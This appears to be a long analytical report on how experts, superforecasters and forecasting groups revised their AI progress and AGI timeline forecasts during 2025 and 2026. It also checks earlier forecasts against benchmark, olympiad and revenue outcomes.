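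Companies could increase thinking time from almost none to about a minute, but there aren't enough chips in the world to increase it to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. They also have to use the extra computing power again for every question. Wiblin adds that the longer tasks on METR's time horizon benchmark came with similarly large increases in cost, and that in some cases an agent cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer.

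Companies pay for training only once, but more reinforcement learning may not be a cheaper way to keep improving models. Ord estimates that it may be only a millionth as efficient in its use of computing power as the older method, in which a model learns to predict text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own practice material, much of it failed attempts. After hundreds of pages of reasoning, it learns only whether the final answer was right, not which steps helped or went wrong. Companies got a large gain by scaling this training up from almost nothing, but Wiblin says there are not enough chips to scale it up another thousandfold.

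Under both cost arguments, two sources of recent gains could not keep growing as quickly in 2026 and 2027, whether or not progress slowed in 2025. This is a good reason to expect slower progress only if companies have no other ways to improve their models.

#### Older doubts

People also gave more weight to arguments that had been around for years, such as that AI models don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee improves for months, whereas a model quickly levels off. Researchers made little visible progress in 2025 on this problem, known as continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted.

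Two more of the older arguments concern the automation of AI research. Software engineering is only part of that research, so if programming gets faster, some other step might soon become the bottleneck. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company whose code is almost all written by AI might need that help just to keep its old pace. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, left this second effect out of its first model, and adding it moved the project's forecasts one to two years later. That revision did not depend on any AI result from 2025.

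A known argument should change a forecast only if new evidence supports it or the forecaster had never properly thought about it. Both seem to have happened in 2025. The same combination had shortened Samotsvety's forecasts in January 2023.

Wiblin is not very confident in his explanation. He points out that AI companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until the gains shrank and then found another. They first trained models on more and more text, then used human feedback to make them better assistants, and then turned to reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Overall progress could therefore stay steady even though the gains from each method shrink. In his view, people inside and outside the companies could only guess whether they would find another method in 2026.

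### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published his probabilities before and after the change, with his reasons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he forecast when AI would be able to do all AI research and development (R&D) without people.

| Period in which AI becomes able to do all AI R&D | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast after GPT-5 |
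|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt lowered his probability for the years before 2029 from 25% to 15%. He moved five of those ten percentage points to 2029 through 2032 and the other five to later years. The passage of time explains little of this drop. If he had put 1% on the first eight months of 2025, ruling out those months would have lowered the 25% only to about 24%.

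His main reason was that a jump he had considered plausible did not happen. He had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might produce models that could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. Instead, he saw progress without very large jumps, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. He expected it to double every 170 days from then on and to reach two weeks of work at the start of 2028. That implies a time horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025, less than a third of the eight hours he had thought possible.

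Greenblatt lengthened his forecast in a year when progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate. This is consistent if he had seen a fair chance of even faster progress. Suppose a forecaster gives such a jump a 30% chance and plans to raise her forecast for 2029 from 25% to 45% if it comes. If it doesn't, she must lower her forecast to about 16% to be consistent, because 30% of 45 plus 70% of 16 is about 25. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to Greenblatt's 15%.

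He expected AI R&D to start speeding up substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which was about four years away if task length doubled every 170 days. He gave about a 25% chance that models would get there by the start of 2028, which would take a doubling every 96 days. From that point, he thought AI would probably need more than another year before it could do all research engineering, and three to eighteen months beyond that for the rest of R&D. He concluded that most routes to full automation before 2028 now involved a breakthrough that departed from the trend.

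Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* team, looked at the same trend and expected AI sooner. Much of the difference was over whether progress would accelerate before models could do month-long tasks. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that such an acceleration would make the time horizon double at least twice as fast as the 170-day trend, and Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. Another year of data on trend would do little to settle the disagreement, because both could explain it.

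#### The timing of o3

Greenblatt noticed that the 2025 data also fitted a single bump at o3, followed by a return to roughly the historical rate. He dated o3 by its public release in 2025, but OpenAI had announced it on 20 December 2024. Metaculus users could have reacted then, so their median forecast of July 2031 may already have reflected the bump.

Forecasters who had already shortened their timelines after the o3 announcement may have seen the rest of 2025 as a year of ordinary progress, and those who had expected o3 to begin a faster trend then had reason to lengthen their timelines again. A forecaster who had ignored the announcement would have found the year's progress much more impressive. Reacting quickly to good news can make a later revision in the other direction more likely, even if neither revision is a mistake.

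#### Objections to relying on GPT-5

A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to match competitors as cheaply as possible, or to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, while it kept developing better models. In that case a modest GPT-5 would be weak evidence about what AI companies could build.

The objection is a good one against people who lengthened their forecasts because one product disappointed them, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. It matters less for Redwood Research's post, which used the trend across all the year's models and noted that companies had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. A second reader objected that the benchmarks covered only a narrow part of real software work. That would make them a poor guide to the automation of R&D, but a forecast based on them could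 be either too early or too late.

### Correction, fair response or new mistake

If the lengthening corrected an overreaction, forecasts should first have become much shorter after o1 and o3. The public statements of early 2025 fit this pattern, and so does the failed hope that skill in mathematics would spread to other work. Metaculus fits it less well, because its median date at the start of 2025 was only three months earlier than in the spring of 2023. Its forecasters could have overreacted between the two 2025 readings, but nothing on record shows that they did.

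Greenblatt's figures are the best evidence that forecasters responded reasonably. Greenblatt, a specialist who had thought a jump plausible and not seen it, lowered his forecast by ten points for the start of 2029 and five for the start of 2033, which suggests about seven points for the middle of 2031. The Metaculus crowd's forecast for that date fell by 6 to 17 points beyond what the passage of time explains. The milestones differ, and the crowd had five more months of news, but the comparison suggests that the crowd moved about as far as Greenblatt if the low end of that range is right, and more than twice as far if the high end is.

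The trends gave less support to the pessimists. 80,000 Hours (2026), which republished Wiblin's piece, cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On that index, the best available model improved twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. Wiblin accepts that the long-run increase might be closer to a straight line and that much of any speed-up probably came from longer thinking, but he still thinks the index is enough to rule out a slowdown.

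Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI R&D were mostly on target. Half of that group expected HLMI by 2030, so people with short forecasts had seen roughly the progress they predicted.

Todd describes how a reasonable person could still underestimate progress. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often forecast a rate halfway between it and the old one. The faster trend continued, and by the end of 2025 he had revised his forecasts toward faster progress, while the Metaculus median was moving the other way.

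Later revisions also contradicted the longer forecasts. 80,000 Hours added a note to its article saying that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that AI would soon start to improve itself very rapidly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The same month, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. These revisions drew on evidence that nobody had in late 2025, so they suggest that the longer forecasts were wrong but not that they were careless.

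Forecasters were probably right to lower their chances of AGI in the next three or four years when the jump did not come, but many then seem to have gone too far by inferring a general slowdown from the cost arguments. Those arguments gave good reasons to think that longer thinking and reinforcement learning would stop producing such large gains, but they could not show that companies would fail to find a replacement, and companies had found one each time before.

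## 2025 and 2026: repeated panel waves and faster progress

Late in 2025, while many forecasts were still lengthening, programmers began to report that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had become good enough to use. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) credits the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop", but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin had just published an explanation of why forecasts had lengthened, and he now thinks it may be the worst-timed piece he has ever published.

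Wiblin thinks the models had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task, without overcoming older obstacles such as continual learning. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step task about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes it about 78% of the time. Small, steady gains in reliability can therefore make a frustrating model useful quite suddenly. Opinion changed much more sharply than the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stayed on the faster trend it had followed since 2024.

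LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asked the same people the same question before and after this change of mood.

### The question LEAP repeated

In the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, and again in its eighth, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by the end of 2040. Both times it used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies the way geologists rank earthquakes. The scale has ten levels, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* shows that respondents chose only among the top six, dividing 100% among them.

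| Level | Technology of the | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Millennium | Agriculture, the wheel |
| 10 | Epoch | The rise of humans |

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's average level and compared matched respondents, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The last column below uses the names of the levels to convert the averages into how often such a technology comes along. For example, a technology of the century is ten times as rare as a technology of the decade.

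| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change | Rarity implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | Once in 72 years, then once in 115 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | Once in 32 years, then once in 78 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | Once in 15 years, then once in 18 |

An expert could produce a rise of 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". That is a moderate revision for nine months. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and in spring 2026 they were almost exactly where the experts had been the previous summer. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, months of debate had barely brought experts and superforecasters closer together. LEAP has no teams or debate, yet its two groups converged. News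 may have had more effect than discussion, although the two projects asked different questions.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of the falls probably reflect real changes of mind, and others may come from people answering a vague question differently on a different day. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, these percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 participants were experts, because the panel began with only 60 superforecasters. The experts' average change would then have a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise of 0.20 is very unlikely to be noise.

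A change in who answered is also unlikely to explain the shift. The whole expert group, including people who answered only one of the two waves, gave a 63% chance of level 8 or higher in 2025 and 70% in 2026. Among matched experts, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But the 264 are only about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who began the panel, and those who left may have revised differently.

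The Forecasting Research Institute will not score the answers, because it considers the question inherently subjective. In the first wave it offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations, but none for being right about 2040. A panellist therefore faces no penalty for raising her answer because everyone around her is excited.

Augenblick and Rabin's movement test uses only the forecasts, so it works even on a question that never resolves. The experts' average probability of level 8 or higher moved away from 50%, which gives an excess movement of about −0.02 and no sign of overreaction. But the test is for individuals, and a single shift shared by the whole panel is too little evidence to judge them.

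The two waves also fell on either side of the gloomy autumn of 2025. Panellists might have lowered their forecasts in October and raised them again in January, or they might have ignored both swings in mood. Two waves show only the net change, so they can't show which happened.

### The time-horizon forecast

In the same wave, the institute asked what time horizon AI would reach at 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the wave opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

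METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the wave closed, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' median was only 18 minutes higher, with more than seven months left.

The panel underestimated how fast the time horizon would grow. The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Wiblin notes that this was METR's trend until the middle of 2024, after which the time horizon doubled about every four months. At the faster rate, the record would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

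Panellists may have forecast this way because they expected the faster trend to fade or thought METR would be slow to test new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release and may skip some models. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos from general release.

But panellists could have known that a stronger model existed before METR published its result. On 7 April, almost two weeks before the wave opened, Donahue (2026) estimated METR's result in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, using the relation between models' general test scores and their time horizons. He put Mythos at about 16 hours, compared with about 12 for the leader at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures appear to be for 50% success, which gives much longer times than the panel's 80% standard. If the 80% record had also risen by a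 third, it would have been about 2 hours. The actual result was more than 3, so even someone who had followed the announcement closely and made this calculation could have been surprised.

The experts' median forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of handling eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the median forecast for the end of 2026 was only 1.2 doublings short of eight hours. Together, the medians suggest that the time horizon would double about every seven months during 2026 and then take roughly three years to double again, though possibly no single expert held both views. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour mark, which implies a much milder slowdown, and the public gave 2037. From the Mythos result, even the old pace of one doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in early 2027.

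The accuracy of a benchmark forecast also depends on how the benchmark's makers run it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that results become more sensitive to analysis choices as models succeed at most of the tasks. When METR fixed a statistical mistake, recent models' time horizons at 50% success fell by up to 20%, and older models' fell by less. A 20% correction would lower the Mythos result by about 37 minutes, twice the gap between that result and the experts' median. Small differences between the panel's forecasts and METR's figures therefore mean little, but the difference between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time is large enough to remain after such corrections.

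The institute's report published the forecasts alongside a result that had nearly overtaken them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that something similar had happened with a coding benchmark in the wave that closed in December 2025.

### AGI dates without an earlier reading

In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. These dates don't show whether forecasters had revised their AGI timelines, although the institute titled its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The impact question was the first that the institute had repeated, so there are no earlier LEAP dates for AGI to compare them with, and other surveys used different milestones.

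Even if the institute repeats the question, the answers will be awkward to compare because the dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Taken at face value, the median forecasts give an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If it does arrive this century, they give a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The overall chance is therefore 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date at about 2057.

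A date of this kind can move later even when a forecaster becomes more confident in AI. For example, a forecaster might see a 25% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100. Her median date, assuming AGI comes this century, is 2050. Strong results then persuade her to raise the chances to 30% and 80%. She now thinks AGI is more likely by either date, but 2050 covers only three-eighths of the probability she gives to this century, so her median date moves past 2050. Readers could see which way opinion had moved only if the institute published the 80% together with the date.

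The institute also described AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes it as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. If a later wave used the footnote's wording, the median might shift only because the definition had changed.

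#### Forecasts of what the panel will think

For AGI, the institute asked when more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that it exists, which may be later than when it first exists. In 2022, three years after AI had won at poker, the median AI researcher still thought it was five years from doing so. A panellist who expects her colleagues to be as slow to notice AGI should give a later date than the one when she expects it to exist. If she later decides that they follow the news better than she had thought, she should bring her date forward, even if her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

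The same problem affects the first wave's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the institute described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress in its first report, on 10 November 2025.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had run together:

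- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the last question, but it summarised that question in a footnote as if it were the second, and it reported the answer as an answer to the first.

The probability a panellist gives to rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". For example, she might expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if it isn't. If she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, she should expect an average share of about 35%. If she instead expects an average share of 23%, she thinks rapid progress is only about 5% likely. Her best estimate of the share also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores single estimates by squared error, so her best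 answer in the first case is the average, 35%. Under a rule based on absolute error, it would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was more than three pages long, and the scenarios took up most of that. titotal reports that one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Some answers are probably plain probabilities and others expected shares, and there is no way to separate them now.

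By early December 2025, the institute had changed the three passages. The corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question's design, saying that they wanted a question they could score and that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that asking about other panellists is useful even when someone's own view never changes, because it separates that view from the panel's. titotal accepts the need for scoring but answers that one question cannot reveal both what a person thinks of AI and what they think of the panel. He recommends asking directly for the chance of each scenario and adding questions about the panel that the institute can score.

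Neither side thinks the error undermines LEAP's other results, but it matters for measuring revisions because clearer wording in a later wave could change the average answer without anyone changing their mind. Adding a direct question now would give later waves a cleaner baseline.

A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, although the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was then mid-2032. The institute asked panellists for the "best" matching scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. As a result, a panellist who moved from expecting almost no progress to expecting the slow scenario would give the same answer both times, and the survey would miss the revision.

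### Later waves

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and the tenth from 16 June to 7 July. Neither wave's published highlights include a repeated question, so the two waves add little to the record of forecast revisions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime and restrictions on AI models. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives.

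In both waves, the institute asked many questions twice, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. The answers show what panellists think would happen in each case, but not whether they have come to expect faster progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. An expert who became certain of rapid progress in June would have no reason to change either estimate.

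The ninth wave also closed just before plainly relevant news. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. Panellists can take the suspension into account only if the institute asks the question again.

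*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a plan to repeat many of the questions over three years, including one about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Repeating a fixed subset every few months would be the most useful design for studying revisions. So far the panel has one repeated question with two readings, which show that opinions moved and roughly how far, but not when.

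### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026 and explained its reasons each time. The forecasts come from a few people who share a model, so they cannot replace a panel's, but changes in who takes part are not a concern. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

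| Published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

#### April: faster coding agents

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their median forecasts earlier by about a year and a half. They had adopted METR's new version of the time horizon, which showed a faster trend, and added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also cited the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents and, with less weight, continued predictions by researchers at AI companies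 that automated research was near.

One reason for Kokotajlo's revision was more subjective. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% success, and he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of his revision. The rest of the revision had better support in data, though the group still relied heavily on one benchmark.

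Wiblin gives several reasons to be careful with that benchmark. It measures well-specified programming tasks, the kind of work AI does best. METR also times people who are new to the code they are working on, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a tenfold error would take about 13 months to make up. METR's usual figure is also for tasks that a model completes half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, the model always succeeds at a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

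The Metaculus median for general AI also moved earlier, by seven months between late January and late February, reversing about a quarter of the delay it had built up over the previous year. The time remaining until the median date fell by about 9%, compared with about 40% for Kokotajlo and 30% for Lifland between January and April. Metaculus users had a month less of news and were forecasting a milestone that includes robotics, so good coding agents should have moved their forecasts less.

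#### August: other ways to reach a date

By August the group had become less comfortable basing forecasts on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call its weaknesses for this purpose "huge". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

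The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

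The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, but they may well have overestimated how much their own product helps them. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Neither figure is therefore a safe starting point. Starting from 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward to about September 2027, and starting from 1.2 puts it back to about May 2029.

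All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which the group found encouraging. It described its forecasts as only slightly shorter, although Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance only by October 2070, a much larger gap than the one between their medians.

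#### November: one report and a large revision

The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast more, having thought in August that even the easier Automated Coder milestone would take until 2030.

The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

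A forecaster should revise a lot when something she thought very unlikely happens, but how much depends on how far she trusts the report. To use invented numbers, she might have given a 10% chance in August to a fast world, in which an estimate like METR's had a 50% chance of appearing by November. In the slow world, it had a 4% chance. When the estimate appears, her probability of being in the fast world should rise to 58%. If METR could easily have overestimated the speed-up, so that such an estimate had a 15% chance of appearing even in the slow world, her probability should rise only to 27%. METR itself would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

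Lifland and colleagues checked the date with several other methods. Most gave dates in 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from Anthropic or describes its work. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

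All three of the group's revisions in 2026 moved its forecasts earlier. Repeated moves in one direction are a sign of underreaction, but if earlier and later were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The group had also moved its forecasts later during 2025. Its record is consistent with having underestimated a real acceleration, though it could also have been following the prevailing mood with better arguments than most.

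The gap between the group and the LEAP panel had become very wide. In November the group's members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Six months earlier, the median LEAP expert's answers had implied about a 20% chance that most panellists would agree by 2039 that AGI exists, on a definition that is probably easier to meet. Some of the gap comes from the time the panel would take to agree, and some from evidence that appeared after May. The rest is a disagreement about how quickly AI can speed up its own development. Asking the same LEAP question again would show how many panellists have changed their views.

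## Checked against results: whose revisions were borne out

Nobody can yet score forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it has not arrived and most of the dates are still in the future. But many of the same forecasters answered questions about benchmark scores, a mathematics competition and the revenue of AI companies that have since been resolved. Those results test the AGI forecasts only indirectly, since a forecaster can be right about benchmarks and wrong about AGI if, for example, benchmarks mostly measure the skills that AI learns most easily. Still, a group that consistently overestimates or underestimates the pace of progress has probably made the same mistake in its longer forecasts.

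### The 2022 tournament three years later

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most accurate group in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

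The two groups differed in how accurately they forecast AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
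| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four came from better language models, so the true factor is between about three and 65. Even the experts gave each result less than a 50% chance, so neither group did well.

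Climate experts also expected faster change in their own field than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts may therefore have been more accurate partly because specialists tend to expect progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly.

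Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and forecasters gain little on such questions by reacting to news. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute found almost no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so the results cannot show which side was right in the tournament's main dispute.

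#### The Olympiad medal

The gold medal surprised the tournament's forecasters more than any other outcome. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a language model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was little evidence of new abilities, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more of that year's problems had been hard, the medal might have come in 2026, and the 2022 forecasts would look slightly better.

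Traders on Manifold had three more years of news. In the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025, the comment thread shows jumps of +20% and +30% beside posts about Google DeepMind's silver-medal result and OpenAI's release of o1, both in 2024. Those jumps were in the right direction, although Manifold ended the market without a result.

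A market on the 2025 contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, stood at 69% after the start of April 2025, when 142 people had traded. Another copy of the market page, presumably saved later because it lists 216 traders, shows 52%. Traders had been arguing about a test in which leading models scored under 5% on written proofs for the US olympiad, and one replied that Google's newer Gemini 2.5 scored about 25%. The price seems to have fallen 17 points in the weeks before AI succeeded, but it was still far closer to the outcome than the 2022 forecasts had been.

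### Metaculus on earlier AI questions

In 2019, Open Philanthropy funded a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased toward faster or slower progress, but forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

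Metaculus did only a little better than a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range of possible answers. An even spread scores zero, and Metaculus averaged 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all settled questions of this type on the site. About 70% of its forecasts beat the even spread. The number of forecasters made no difference to accuracy, at least within the tournament's range of 25 to 100. The largest errors were not close forecasts that a last-minute paper made wrong.

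Prieto doubts that some of the measures are very informative about AI. The question on computing power, for example, tracked a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the 69 questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they test Metaculus users on a quieter period than the one in which the median forecast for general AI fell fastest.

In another analysis, published in March 2023 and summarised by Prieto, forecasts on Metaculus's AI questions were less accurate where forecasters had updated more often and where those updates carried less information. This is consistent with some of the updates being noise. But hard questions also attract more updates, because the evidence keeps changing, so the extra updates may not have caused the errors.

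### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best record of how forecasters responded to a single piece of capability news comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, while the survey was open. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped write up the results, 73% of them said they had some experience working on or studying AI, in most cases five years or less.

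| Question | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; a human expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
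| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it on average, but on revenue only 58% did.

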